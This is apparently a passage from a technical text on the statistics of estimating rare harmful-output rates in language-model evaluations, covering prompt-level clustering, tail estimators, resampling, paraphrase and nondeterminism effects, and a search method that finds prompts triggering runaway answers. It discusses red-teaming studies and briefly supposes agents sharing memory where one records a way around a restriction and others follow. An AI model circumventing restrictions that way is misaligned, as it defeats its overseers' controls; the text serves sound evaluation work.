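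Even together, the average and variance of p do not determine how likely a failure is across many completions of one prompt. A beta distribution with a = 1/110 and b = 999/110 has the same average and variance as Example B. With two completions per prompt, both populations produce no failures for 99.81% of prompts, one failure for 0.18% and two for 0.01%, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. But the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 completions of one random prompt is 0.042 in the beta population and 0.010 in Example B. About one prompt in 2,000 in the beta population has p above 0.2, while no prompt in Example B does.

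This also limits forecasts about repeated use. The chance of no failure in k completions, E[(1 − p)^k], depends on the first k moments of the distribution of p. With K completions per prompt, an evaluator can estimate this chance from the counts alone for k up to K. For larger k, the evaluator must also assume a shape for the distribution, such as the beta family.

If the population is known to contain only a few kinds of prompt, a few completions per prompt are enough in principle to recover the distribution of p. *Learning Mixtures of Arbitrary Distributions over Large Discrete Domains* (2012) shows how to do this with 2r − 1 draws per unit when p takes r distinct values, or three completions per prompt for the two values in Example B. However, small errors in the estimated moments can produce large errors in the recovered distribution, so the method can require an enormous number of prompts.

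Without such a restriction, one can at best approximate the distribution. Statisticians describe the problem as one of N coins with unknown biases, each tossed t times. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) estimates the first t moments and uses them to recover the distribution of biases with an error of order 1/t in earth mover's distance. Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) instead chooses the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable. According to *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024), the error of this method is also of order 1/t when t is at most of order log N.

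Such a guarantee is too coarse for rare failures. Example B is only 0.001 away from a population where nothing ever fails, because turning one into the other means moving 1% of the probability a distance of 0.1. With t = 100, an error of order 1/t is about 0.01, ten times that distance. The guarantee covers the worst case, and in Example B the counts would give a much more accurate estimate, because a risky prompt averages ten failures in 100 completions. But an evaluator who doesn't know the population in advance can't rely on such a clear separation.

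The same problem arises with severity scores at any fixed threshold. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) uses the fact that the number of a unit's observations at or below a fixed threshold is binomial, with a probability that varies between units. A pooled sample of scores with few completions per prompt therefore also reveals little about how the prompts differ.

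### Spread that comes from noise

Finite sampling can also make prompts with the same failure probability appear to differ. Suppose 10,000 prompts all have p = 0.01 and the evaluator samples 100 completions of each. Most prompts will have no failures or one, but about five will have six or more by chance. The highest observed rate will be 0.06 or 0.07 in more than nine out of ten such evaluations.

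A tail fit to these rates would extrapolate their noise. Suppose the ten highest rates are 0.07 once, 0.06 four times and 0.05 five times, which is typical. Fitting a line through these ten points, as Jones and colleagues do, predicts a failure probability of about 0.14 for the worst of a million queries, 14 times the true value. Their test with sampled answers could not have revealed such an error, because they checked the forecasts against rates that also came from counts. A forecast can match the highest observed rate among new queries and still be well above the highest p.

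The overall spread is easy to correct. If μ is the average of p, the variance of the observed rates is

Var(p) · (1 − 1/K) + μ(1 − μ)/K

The second term, the sampling noise, is 0.000099 in the example. This accounts for all of the variance, so an evaluator who subtracts the noise will find that the prompts hardly differ, if at all. The correction does not show whether a particular prompt with a high rate is really risky.

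To show that, the evaluator can take the ten prompts with the highest rates and sample 1,000 new completions of each. The new rates will be close to 0.01, and the check adds only 10,000 completions to the original million. The 2019 paper on coins outlines an algorithm with a similar split. It uses the first half of each coin's tosses to sort the coins into groups and the second half to estimate the moments within each group. If it used the same tosses for both steps, the luck that put a coin in a high group would also inflate the estimate of its bias.

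Fresh completions of the top prompts don't improve the estimates for prompts that showed no failures. With K = 100, a prompt with p = 0.001 shows no failures about 90% of the time, and is then indistinguishable from a prompt with p = 0.000001 that also shows none. The score −log(−log p) is not finite for an observed rate of zero. Jones and colleagues needed at least ten queries with some failures to fit their line, so they sampled 500 answers per query where 100 had produced too few such queries.

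Angell and colleagues' importance sampling method, described above, reweights answers from an unsafe version of the model. It can give estimates far below 1/K because a harmful answer can have a tiny weight, and one of their estimates is 5 × 10⁻¹². They compared the method with 10,000 ordinary completions per query, but left out queries for which none of those completions was harmful. The agreement they report therefore supports estimates down to about 0.0001, but the comparison doesn't test the much smaller ones. The estimate will usually be too low if the unsafe version seldom produces the kind of harmful answer that the original model is most likely to give. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack.

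## How many prompts a tail estimate rests on

Suppose an evaluator samples 100 completions of each of 50 prompts and sees no failures. In Example B, where one prompt in 100 fails with probability 0.1 per completion and the rest never fail, the chance of this result is about 60%. That is roughly the chance that none of the 50 prompts is risky (0.99^50, or 0.605), because a risky prompt would almost certainly fail at least once in 100 completions. If the 5,000 completions were independent and had the same average failure probability, 0.001, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%.

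### What a clean result rules out

If n independent trials produce no failures, the rule of three gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper limit for the failure probability, because a higher probability would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In one of Kaur's examples, 520 prompts without a harmful answer give a limit of 0.57%.

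The upper limit depends on whether completions or prompts count as trials. With 5,000 completions as trials, the limit is 0.0006, which is below the true average of 0.001. Every evaluation of Example B with no failures gives this limit, so a limit that should be wrong at most 5% of the time is wrong about 60% of the time. With 50 prompts as trials, the limit is 3/50, or 0.06. The evaluator can conclude only that up to 6% of prompts may be risky enough to fail within 100 completions. The average failure probability could also be nearly 6%, since those prompts might fail every time.

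Sampling a million completions of each prompt would not lower the 6%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure in Example B, an evaluator who samples 100 completions per prompt needs 299 prompts, or 29,900 completions. With 10 completions per prompt, the evaluator needs 459 prompts and 4,590 completions. With one completion per prompt, the evaluator needs 2,995 prompts and 2,995 completions.

Published results do not always make clear whether they count prompts or answers. Kaur discusses the model card, a developer's summary of a model's tests, for Anthropic's Claude 2. The developers sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which an answer was more harmful than a standard refusal. Four prompts out of 328 give a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with such an answer. But users receive answers, and a count of prompts does not give the share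 of answers that are harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half the answers were bad.

### The design effect

Shared risk also makes an average less precise. For m prompts with K completions each, so that N = mK, the earlier formula for the variance of the pooled average can be rewritten as

Var(X̄) = (σ²/N) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

The bracket is the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of cultural values, credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It also gives the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert's name for ignoring the problem, pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent. Dividing N by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

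N_eff = mK / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

In Example B, ρ is about 0.099, so the design effect for K = 100 is 10.8 and the 5,000 completions are equivalent to about 460 independent ones. As K grows with the same 50 prompts, the effective sample size approaches m/ρ, which is about 505, so K = 100 already gives over 90% of the maximum. The standard error of the average is about 0.0015, which is larger than the average itself.

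Measured correlations can be much higher. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 programming problems, at a temperature of 0.3. They excluded two models with different settings from their summary figures. For the other 14, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74, and about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. With ρ = 0.74, unlimited runs of a problem are worth only 1/ρ, or about 1.34, independent results. Intervals that treated each model's 495 runs as independent were about half as wide as a claim about new problems required. With correct intervals, the data could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking.

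These correlations come from tasks with average success rates between 31% and 87%, so they do not apply to rare failures. Higher temperatures would probably lower the correlations too.

The chance of a test without failures depends on more of the mixing distribution than ρ. Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into the formula for this chance gives only a rough guide, and recommends a beta-binomial model instead. The shortcut works well in Example B, where it gives 0.999^460, or about 0.63, and the true probability is 0.605. But in a beta population with the same average and correlation, the true probability is only 0.32. The beta-binomial model is exactly right for that population but badly wrong for Example B.

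A clean result also can't be used to estimate ρ, because every grade is zero. The evaluator has to take ρ from other data or assume the worst case. In the worst case, ρ = 1 and the effective sample size is 50, which again gives the limit of 0.06.

### The Hill estimator in a time series

For the Hill estimator, what matters is whether extremes occur together. Drees credits Hsing (1991) and an unpublished 1990 manuscript by Rootzén, Leadbetter and de Haan with early proofs that the estimator remains approximately normal when the data are a mixing time series. Its variance does change. Let χₕ be the chance, at very high thresholds, that an observation h steps after an exceedance is also an exceedance. Then

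Var(γ̂) ≈ (γ²/k) · [1 + 2(χ₁ + χ₂ + χ₃ + …)]

This follows from a result in *The tail empirical process of regularly varying functions* (Kulik, Soulier and Wintenberger, 2015) on how the numbers of exceedances of different levels vary together. The Hill estimator uses exceedances of every level above the threshold, but the threshold also depends on the data. These two effects cancel, except for the joint exceedances of the threshold, so the formula needs only the χₕ. For the absolute values of an autoregressive series with heavy-tailed shocks, χₕ = |φ|^(h/γ), and summing these gives the factor quoted earlier from Drees.

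The formula requires the sum to be finite. Kulik and colleagues ensure this with a condition under which dependence fades exponentially. They also describe a series that violates the condition and whose exceedance counts have a non-normal limit. For completions of a single prompt in Example A, χₕ is 1/2 at every distance, so the sum is infinite and the formula does not apply.

### The Hill estimator with shared prompts

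A similar formula holds when there are many prompts and K is fixed. If the scores are arranged in a table with one row for each prompt and one column for each of its K completions, the scores in a column are independent because they come from different prompts. The Hill estimate from the k/K largest scores in one column has variance Kγ²/k.

Two columns are dependent because they share their prompts. *On Tail Index Estimation based on Multivariate Data* shows that the covariance between two such estimates is χ times their variance, where χ is the within-prompt tail dependence. The average of the K estimates then has variance

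(1/K²) · [K + K(K − 1)χ] · Kγ²/k = (γ²/k) · [1 + (K − 1)χ]

The Hill estimate from the pooled sample has the same variance in the limit, because all the columns have the same distribution. *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* (2021) also covers dependent samples of different sizes, which arise when some prompts have fewer completions than others.

In both formulas, the bracketed term is one plus the average number of other exceedances that accompany each exceedance. In a mixing series, this number approaches a fixed value as the series gets longer, but for prompts it is (K − 1)χ, which grows with K.

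In Example A, χ is 1/2. With K = 100 the bracket is 50.5, so the top 500 of 5,000 scores count as only about 10 independent exceedances (500/50.5). The standard error of the Hill estimate is therefore about 32% of γ (1/√10 ≈ 0.32), whereas the usual formula, γ/√k, gives 4.5% of γ.

If the evaluator uses a fixed top fraction q of the scores, then k = qmK, and the effective number of exceedances approaches qm/χ as K grows. For 50 prompts and the top 10% of scores, this limit is 10.

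| Completions per prompt | Scores in the top 10% | Effective number | Standard error as a share of γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 45% |
| 10 | 50 | 9.1 | 33% |
| 100 | 500 | 9.9 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 10.0 | 32% |

Going from 10 to 100 completions per prompt adds 4,500 scores but almost no information about the population's tail index. Raising the threshold makes the estimate less precise, because the top 1% of the 5,000 scores is equivalent to only about one independent exceedance. Sampling one completion from each of 1,000 prompts would give 100 independent exceedances in the top 10%, and a standard error of 10%.

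The difference matters most when extrapolating far beyond the data. With 10% of scores above a threshold of 9, a power law with γ = 1 gives a probability of 0.0009 for a score above 999. Lowering γ by 32% reduces this probability to 0.0001, while raising γ by 32% increases it to 0.003. Changing γ by the usual standard error of 4.5% would give a range of only 0.0007 to 0.0011.

### Distinct prompts and effective prompts

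On average, about 22 of the 50 prompts in Example A have at least one score above 9. This is more than twice the effective number of prompts because the five riskiest prompts account for about 62% of these scores. The riskiest prompt has 85 scores above 9 on average, the tenth riskiest has 16, and the twentieth has fewer than two.

An evaluator can calculate an effective number of prompts from such counts. If nᵢ of the top k scores come from prompt i, it is

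k² / (n₁² + n₂² + … + n_m²)

If 22 prompts each supplied the same number of scores, the result would be 22. The sum of squares counts each exceedance once for itself and once for each companion from the same prompt, so this is the same calculation as k/[1 + (K − 1)χ], but with observed companions instead of expected ones. Putting the expected counts for Example A into the formula gives 9.4, slightly less than 9.9, because χ(x) is 0.53 at a threshold of 9 and reaches 0.5 only in the limit.

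The variance formula assumes a large number of prompts, and here there are only 50. *GYROval* notes that clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and puts the usual minimum at about 50. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. Fifty prompts just meet the minimum for an average, but a tail estimate that depends mainly on about ten of them is closer to the case of 11 to 20 clusters. The 32% is therefore a rough figure, and an interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate may be misleading.

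### When completions count almost fully

The effective number is much higher when the heavy tail lies within each prompt. In the population where half the prompts have scale 1 and half have scale 3, with Pareto noise of index 2, about 10% of scores exceed 7.07. Above that level, the log excess of a score is exponential with mean 1/2, whichever prompt it comes from. The top 500 scores therefore give 500 independent log excesses, and the standard error of γ̂ really is 4.5%. This agrees with the formula, since χ is zero in the limit.

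The effective number calculated from the counts is far too low here. It cannot exceed the number of prompts, and for this population it is about 29. Even if all 50 prompts were identical, it would be only about 46, because with ten exceedances per prompt, many pairs share a prompt by chance. Using χ(x) at the threshold in the variance formula, instead of its limit, causes the same error. The effective number from the counts is therefore best read as a cautious figure.

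Similarly, *The tail empirical process for some long memory sequences* (2010) finds that in the time series it studies, the Hill estimator has the same variance, γ²/k, as it does for independent data, however slowly the dependence fades.

Extrapolation requires both the tail index and the share of scores above the threshold, and this share still depends on the prompts. In the population with two scales, a completion exceeds 7.07 with probability 0.02 or 0.18, depending on its prompt. The correlation between two such events for the same prompt is 0.071, so the design effect is 8. The standard error of the estimated share is 12% of its value, compared with 4% for independent completions.

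Even when χ is small, the sample may not include the prompts that matter. In the earlier population where 2% of prompts have a heavier tail, χ is also zero in the limit. Yet a sample of 50 prompts can easily miss all of the 2%, and no number of completions from those 50 would reveal them.

### Resampling and omitting prompts

An evaluator can avoid these formulas by measuring how much the estimate varies with the choice of prompts. A useful first step is to report how many prompts supply the top k scores, how many each one supplies, and the resulting effective number of prompts.

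The evaluator then resamples whole prompts, a form of the bootstrap. Each resample consists of 50 prompts drawn with replacement from the 50 in the sample, along with all 100 completions of each drawn prompt. The evaluator recalculates the Hill estimate from the top 10% of scores in each resample. Some prompts appear twice or more, and any given prompt is missing from about 36% of resamples. The standard deviation of the estimates from a few thousand resamples is the standard error.

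Resampling individual completions from the pooled file would ignore which completions share a prompt and give a standard error close to the misleading 4.5%. Resampling completions only within their own prompts would keep the same 50 prompts every time, so it would miss the variation that comes from drawing different prompts.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on averages, using 1,000 simulated data sets for each of three models, with 99 problems and five runs per problem. When they resampled whole problems, the nominal 95% intervals contained the population average in 93.5% to 94.8% of cases. Intervals that pooled all runs contained it in only 60% to 72%. Resampling the runs too, after drawing the problems, counts part of the run-to-run noise twice, but here it widened the intervals by less than 5%.

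These results may not hold for tails. A resample cannot contain a prompt riskier than any in the original sample, so the standard error of a tail estimate is likely to be too small. If a test has no failures, every resample also has none, so the bootstrap is useless and the limit of 3/50 is a better guide.

Time series analysts resample or compare blocks of consecutive observations. *On the Asymptotics of Extremal ℓ^p-Blocks Cluster Inference* (Buriticá and Wintenberger, 2022) divides a series into such blocks and assumes that dependence fades with distance. In a file of completions, the content of a block depends on the file's sort order. If the file cycles through 50 prompts, a block of 100 lines has two completions of each prompt. The blocks then resemble one another, so comparing them reveals almost nothing about how the estimate would change with different prompts.

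The evaluator can also recalculate the estimate with each prompt left out in turn, to see how much it depends on any single prompt. About one sample in ten from Example A includes a prompt with a rate λ below 0.002. Suppose the riskiest prompt has λ = 0.002 and the scores of the other 49 match the population. Leaving out the riskiest prompt then lowers the Hill estimate, calculated on the top 10% of scores, from 1.49 to 1.05. It also lowers the estimated probability of a score above 999 from 0.0049 to 0.0011.

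Such a prompt should stay in the sample, because it belongs to the population and prompts like it produce most of the extreme scores. The large change means that the sample is too small to determine how common these prompts are, and only adding more prompts can fix that.

The units to resample may be larger than single prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how misaligned behaviour arises in language models, treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all their completions as one cluster, which reduces 195 rows of data to 75 clusters in one measurement. According to *GYROval*, Abadie and colleagues showed that the right level of clustering depends on how the data were sampled, not just on whether results within a group are correlated. An evaluator who chose ten topics at random and wrote five prompts on each should therefore resample topics,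 while fifty prompts drawn separately from a log of user requests can serve as 50 units.

### Gaps between completions

In a time series, an analyst can also remove the dependence by declustering: grouping exceedances that occur close together, keeping only the largest in each group and treating these maxima as independent. Drees considers this most suitable for short, clearly separate clusters with a physical meaning. For wave heights off the Dutch coast, for example, analysts kept only the maximum from each storm. For share prices, long volatile periods would leave few clusters, and keeping one value from each would waste much of the data.

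Dependence between completions of the same prompt does not fade with time, so leaving gaps between them does not reduce it. Suppose an evaluator keeps only every tenth completion of each prompt in Example A. This leaves ten completions per prompt, and the top 10% consists of 50 scores. Treating those scores as independent gives a standard error of 14% of γ, but the true standard error is 33%, slightly higher than before thinning. The runs estimator has the same problem because it separates clusters by gaps in the file.

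Declustering by prompt label does work. Keeping only the worst score from each prompt leaves 50 independent values, and in Example A their tail has the same index as the pooled tail. A Hill estimate from the ten largest again has a standard error of about 32%. However, each value is the worst of 100 completions, so their distribution gives the risk of a batch rather than a single completion. The values also approach a power law only at higher levels than single scores do.

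### Dividing the budget between prompts and completions

If completions were the only cost, an evaluator estimating an average should sample one completion per prompt and use as many prompts as possible. Prompts also cost money, because someone has to write or check them. Suppose each new prompt costs c_p and each completion costs c_g, so that the total is m(c_p + Kc_g). The variance of the average is

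Var(X̄) = (1/m) · [V_b + V_w/K]

where V_b is the variance between prompts and V_w is the average variance within them, as in Wang's split. For a fixed budget, minimizing the variance of the average means minimizing the product

(V_b + V_w/K) · (c_p + Kc_g)

Multiplied out, the terms that depend on K are V_b·c_g·K and V_w·c_p/K. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the formula in Zhou and colleagues' paper:

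K = √[(V_w/V_b) · (c_p/c_g)] = √[((1 − ρ)/ρ) · (c_p/c_g)]

In Example B, the best number of completions per prompt, K, is about 3 if a prompt costs the same as a completion and about 30 if it costs 100 times as much. Sampling 100 completions per prompt is best only if a prompt costs about 1,100 times as much as a completion. If the cost ratio is 100, the budget for 50 prompts with 100 completions each would also cover 77 prompts with 30 each. Switching to the second design would raise the effective sample size from about 460 to about 600.

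The same derivation applies to the Hill estimator with a fixed top share of scores, with χ in place of ρ. In Example A, (1 − χ)/χ is 1, so the best K is 10 when the cost ratio is 100. The same budget then covers about 91 prompts, and the effective number of exceedances rises from 10 to about 16.5.

To use these formulas, the evaluator has to know ρ or χ, and estimating either one requires at least two completions per prompt. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem. For rare failures, this pilot would have to be very large, because information about ρ comes from prompts that fail in both of two completions. In Example B, only about one prompt in 10,000 does so.

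The right K depends on the aim. With three completions, a risky prompt in Example B shows no failures 73% of the time. This hardly matters for the average, but three completions are too few to rank prompts or to estimate each prompt's p. Methods such as the ten-point fit of Jones and colleagues require those per-prompt estimates. Estimating a failure probability of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.003 takes about 1,100 completions of a single prompt.

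Some errors remain however the evaluator divides the budget. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates random variation, which averages out over more items, wordings or repetitions, from the effects of the model, temperature and scoring method. For example, a judge that misses a certain kind of harm will still miss it if the evaluator adds more prompts.

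### When the benchmark is the whole population

The 50 prompts may be the only ones of interest. A company might use the same 50 prompts every day, or a developer might want to know only whether a new model does better than the old one on a fixed benchmark. The choice of prompts then adds no sampling error, and the variance of the average is V_w/(mK).

The objection is correct for that question. It even justifies the limit of 0.0006 from the clean result. If the 50 prompts have failure probabilities p₁, …, p₅₀ with average p̄, the chance of no failure in 100 completions of each is

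(1 − p₁)^100 · … · (1 − p₅₀)^100 ≤ e^(−5,000·p̄)

This is below 5% whenever p̄ exceeds 3/5,000, or 0.0006, so 0.0006 is a valid limit for the average risk of these 50 prompts, even though it is wrong for the population they came from.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for accuracy scores in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. They call performance on a fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy, and performance on the wider population of similar questions generalized accuracy. According to NIST's summary of this work, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Zhou and colleagues calculated intervals for both new problems and the fixed benchmark. The pooled interval was about half as wide as it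 should be for new problems, but about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed benchmark.

Keller and colleagues also fit statistical models that give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions. Those assumptions are a serious drawback for tail estimates, because they may concern prompts riskier than any in the data.

A stronger version of the objection is that benchmarks are seldom random samples, so the population is a fiction. Zhou and colleagues accept this about their own problems, which were the most recent ones available, and call it an idealization to treat them as a sample from a population. But if the prompts are not a random sample, the error for new prompts is unknown and may be larger than the one calculated above. As Kaur points out, without an assumption that links the test prompts to those in use, a test that finds no failures puts no upper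 limit on the failure rate in use.

Treating the benchmark as the whole population has another drawback for a tail estimate. With 50 fixed prompts from Example A, it removes the between-prompt error, but the pooled tail of those prompts is not a power law, so there is no longer a reason to extend the Hill estimate's power law beyond the data.

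## Cases where both kinds of dependence occur

Both independence assumptions of the two-stage model can fail. Prompts may be variants of one another, and completions may share a conversation, a server or a software environment. Some estimation methods also produce each new prompt by altering the last one.

### New wordings of old queries

In the paraphrase experiment mentioned earlier, Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 reword 309 harmful queries 25 times each. The rewordings often changed the failure probability by several powers of ten, even though they were not attacks. For Phi-4, the estimated p for a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² in the original wording to 0.0015 in the riskiest rewording. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the question about xenophobic attitudes rose from 0.0002 to 0.45.

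The highest of 25 estimates is likely an overestimate, but the differences remained large in fresh samples. For 100 of the queries, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers to the original and 100 to the riskiest rewording. The share of queries with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original to 61% with the rewording for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

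They used the same texts to test their forecast of worst-query risk, 1 − F(τ)^n. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to evaluation and the rest to deployment, then estimated F from the evaluation set. They call the forecast reliable and plot the fit, but do not quantify the error.

The description implies they split individual texts, not whole queries. If so, the chance that a query has no rewording in the evaluation part is 0.7^25, or about 0.013%, and all 309 queries would appear there in about 96% of such splits. The test therefore covers new wordings of known queries, but real users also ask new questions.

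Suppose one query in 50 is risky, half the wordings of each risky query have p above τ, and no other text does, so 1% of all texts are above τ. If texts are split at random, the shares above τ in the two parts typically differ by about 0.25 percentage points. Splitting by query instead raises the typical difference to about 0.89 points. A forecast can therefore easily pass a test that splits by text and still be inaccurate for new queries.

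The formula also assumes that the n new texts are independent. In the same example, it gives a 92% chance that at least one of 250 new texts is above τ. This is correct if each text comes from a different query, but the chance is 18% if the texts are 25 wordings of each of ten new queries.

### Query, wording and completion

We can extend the model to three levels. Let ηᵢ describe the risk of query i, θᵢⱼ the risk of its j-th wording, and Xᵢⱼₗ the grade of the l-th completion of that wording:

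ηᵢ ~ H, independently for each query

θᵢⱼ given ηᵢ ~ G(· | ηᵢ), independently for each wording

Xᵢⱼₗ given θᵢⱼ ~ F(· | θᵢⱼ), independently for each completion

With A queries, B wordings of each and C completions of each wording, the variance of the average is

Var(X̄) = V_query/A + V_wording/(AB) + V_completion/(ABC)

The three V's are the variances between queries, between wordings of a query, and between completions of a wording. More wordings reduce the second and third terms, but only more queries reduce the first.

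For the Hill estimator, we again count the exceedances that accompany each exceedance. Let χ₁ be the chance, at high thresholds, that another completion of the same wording also exceeds the threshold, and χ₂ the chance for a completion of another wording of the same query. Then

Var(γ̂) ≈ (γ²/k) · [1 + (C − 1)χ₁ + (B − 1)C·χ₂]

Suppose an evaluator has 20 queries, 25 wordings of each query and 10 completions of each wording, with χ₁ = 0.5 and χ₂ = 0.2. The bracket is 53.5, so the top 500 of the 5,000 scores count as about nine independent exceedances. An analyst who grouped completions only by wording would leave out the last term and get 91. The weaker dependence has the greater effect because each completion shares its query with 240 completions of other wordings, but shares its wording with only nine.

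Describing the paraphrase experiment with three levels is still a simplification. Angell and colleagues asked for all 25 rewordings of a query in a single list, so Grok-3 generated each one with the earlier ones in its context. The rewordings are therefore serially dependent, and probably more varied than 25 separate requests would have produced.

### Completions that are not independent given the prompt

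The table lists common ways this independence fails. The last column gives the unit an evaluator would have to repeat to get independent evidence.

| Source | Kind of dependence | Unit to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Turns of one conversation | Serial, with shared risk from the opening | Whole conversation |
| Agents that write to a common memory or environment | Serial, and shared by all agents using it | Group of agents with a fresh copy |
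| Model updated during sampling | Shared within each version | Model version |
| Server conditions that change over time | Shared at any one time, serial over time | Period long enough for conditions to vary |
| Reused random seeds | Duplication | Distinct seed |
| Greedy decoding | Duplication, or close to it | Prompt |

In a conversation, the input at each turn includes the earlier turns, so once the model has given part of a harmful answer, that text may make another failure more likely. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their importance sampling to conversations by simulating the user and multiplying the weights of all the model's answers. Each conversation then counts as one observation, so the dependence between its turns no longer matters.

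Agents (models that act through software tools) can affect one another's runs if they can change something they share, such as a memory file. If they can only read the file, it is part of the prompt, and their runs are independent given its contents. If they can also write to it, one agent may record a way around a restriction and cause the others to fail, so adding agents to the same environment provides little new evidence. Giving each agent its own copy would restore independence, but the test would no longer measure the risk of agents working together. The evaluator should instead repeat the test with the whole group.

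If the model is updated during sampling, the pooled failure rate averages the rates of two versions. If p is 0.001 before the update and 0.003 after it, and the evaluator samples equally from both versions, the pooled estimate is about 0.002, which is wrong for both. Two versions are also too few to estimate how much future versions might vary.

Reused seeds can produce duplicate completions even at temperatures above zero. This can happen, for example, with the serving software described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which accepts a seed with each request. An evaluator who cycles through 20 seeds to get 100 completions of a prompt has 20 different draws, each repeated five times.

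### How much repeated calls vary

Greedy decoding should produce the same output every time, but in practice it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to server load. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions, which slightly changes the token scores.

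According to *GYROval*, the laboratory got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs of a large open-weight model at temperature zero. All 1,000 were identical when the software kept the order of additions the same at every batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the processors also affect the output. It reports that the effects are larger for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, because an early rounding difference can change the later steps.

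The 80 different texts are not equivalent to 80 independent completions. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, notes that outputs vary at temperature zero only on the few items where the model is almost evenly split between two options. p is still 0 or 1 for most prompts, but for these near-ties p depends on server load, and completions collected at the same time share the same load.

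Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such variation over time. They gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months, at temperature 1, collecting 6,930 answers. They averaged each group of ten and split the resulting series into cycles of different lengths. Six cycles, with periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days, accounted for 20% of the variance of the averages. They suggested that daily and weekly changes in server load might be the cause but did not test this.

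The true share is probably smaller. They tested about 87 frequencies separately at the 5% level. Six passed, and about four would have passed by chance alone. The variation is also about as large as chance would produce. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of 0.26²/10, or about 0.0068. The actual variance, calculated from the published figures, was about 0.0069, so little of it can be due to real changes over time.

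If the 20% were correct, two answers from the same time would have a correlation of about 0.02. Even at that low correlation, 10,000 answers collected at once would provide only about as much evidence about average performance over a week as 50 independent answers. In a smaller test, *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on one task over five days, including a weekend, and found that average performance was fairly stable.

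Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading measurements evenly over at least a full week. Cycling through the prompts also helps. An evaluator who instead finishes one prompt on Monday and starts the next on Tuesday cannot tell a difference between prompts from a difference between days.

### A judge that misreads a prompt

Grading errors can create shared risk even when the completions are independent. Suppose a judge mistakes a question about a crime novel for a request for help with a real crime, and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless answers. If it grades each answer separately, the grades are still independent given the prompt, but they all reflect the same misreading.

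If the judge misreads one prompt in 100 in this way and the model never actually fails, the recorded data have exactly the distribution of Example B. Collecting more completions would only make the estimate of the judge's error rate more precise, and no analysis of the grades alone could reveal the mistake. The evaluator has to check some answers by hand or with a judge that makes different errors. The check should include unflagged answers, because a judge can also miss real failures. A judge that grades several answers in one request may also create serial dependence, since earlier answers and grades can influence later grades.

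### Markov chains in the space of prompts

Finding very rare failures by random sampling takes many prompts, so some methods search for them step by step. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, RARETRAP. It draws 200 numbers from a normal distribution and uses the geometry of a language model's token representations to convert them into a prompt of about 40 tokens. In the main tests, a failure is an answer that is at least 20,000 tokens long or almost entirely repetition.

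The ten open-weight models in the study decode greedily, so each prompt has one answer, its p is 0 or 1, and all the variation is between prompts. Eshra and colleagues used the providers' default random sampling for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the estimates for these two models also include variation between completions of the same prompt.

RARETRAP breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If F₁, F₂, …, F_m are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

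P(F_m) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F_m | F_(m−1))

One test of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct began with 1,000 independent prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 479 tokens, which became the first threshold. Each of the 100 prompts that produced these answers then started a Markov chain, a sequence in which each state depends only on the previous one. At each step, the method slightly changed the 200 numbers and submitted the resulting prompt. If the answer had at least 479 tokens, the chain moved to the new prompt. Otherwise, the chain stayed at the old prompt, and the method counted that prompt again.

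Nine steps in each chain brought the total back to 1,000 states. The longest tenth of these had at least 992 tokens and started the next round. In that round, 385 of the 1,000 states reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of an answer that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or 0.00385. The procedure took 2,800 queries. The same number of independent prompts would produce only about 11 such answers on average.

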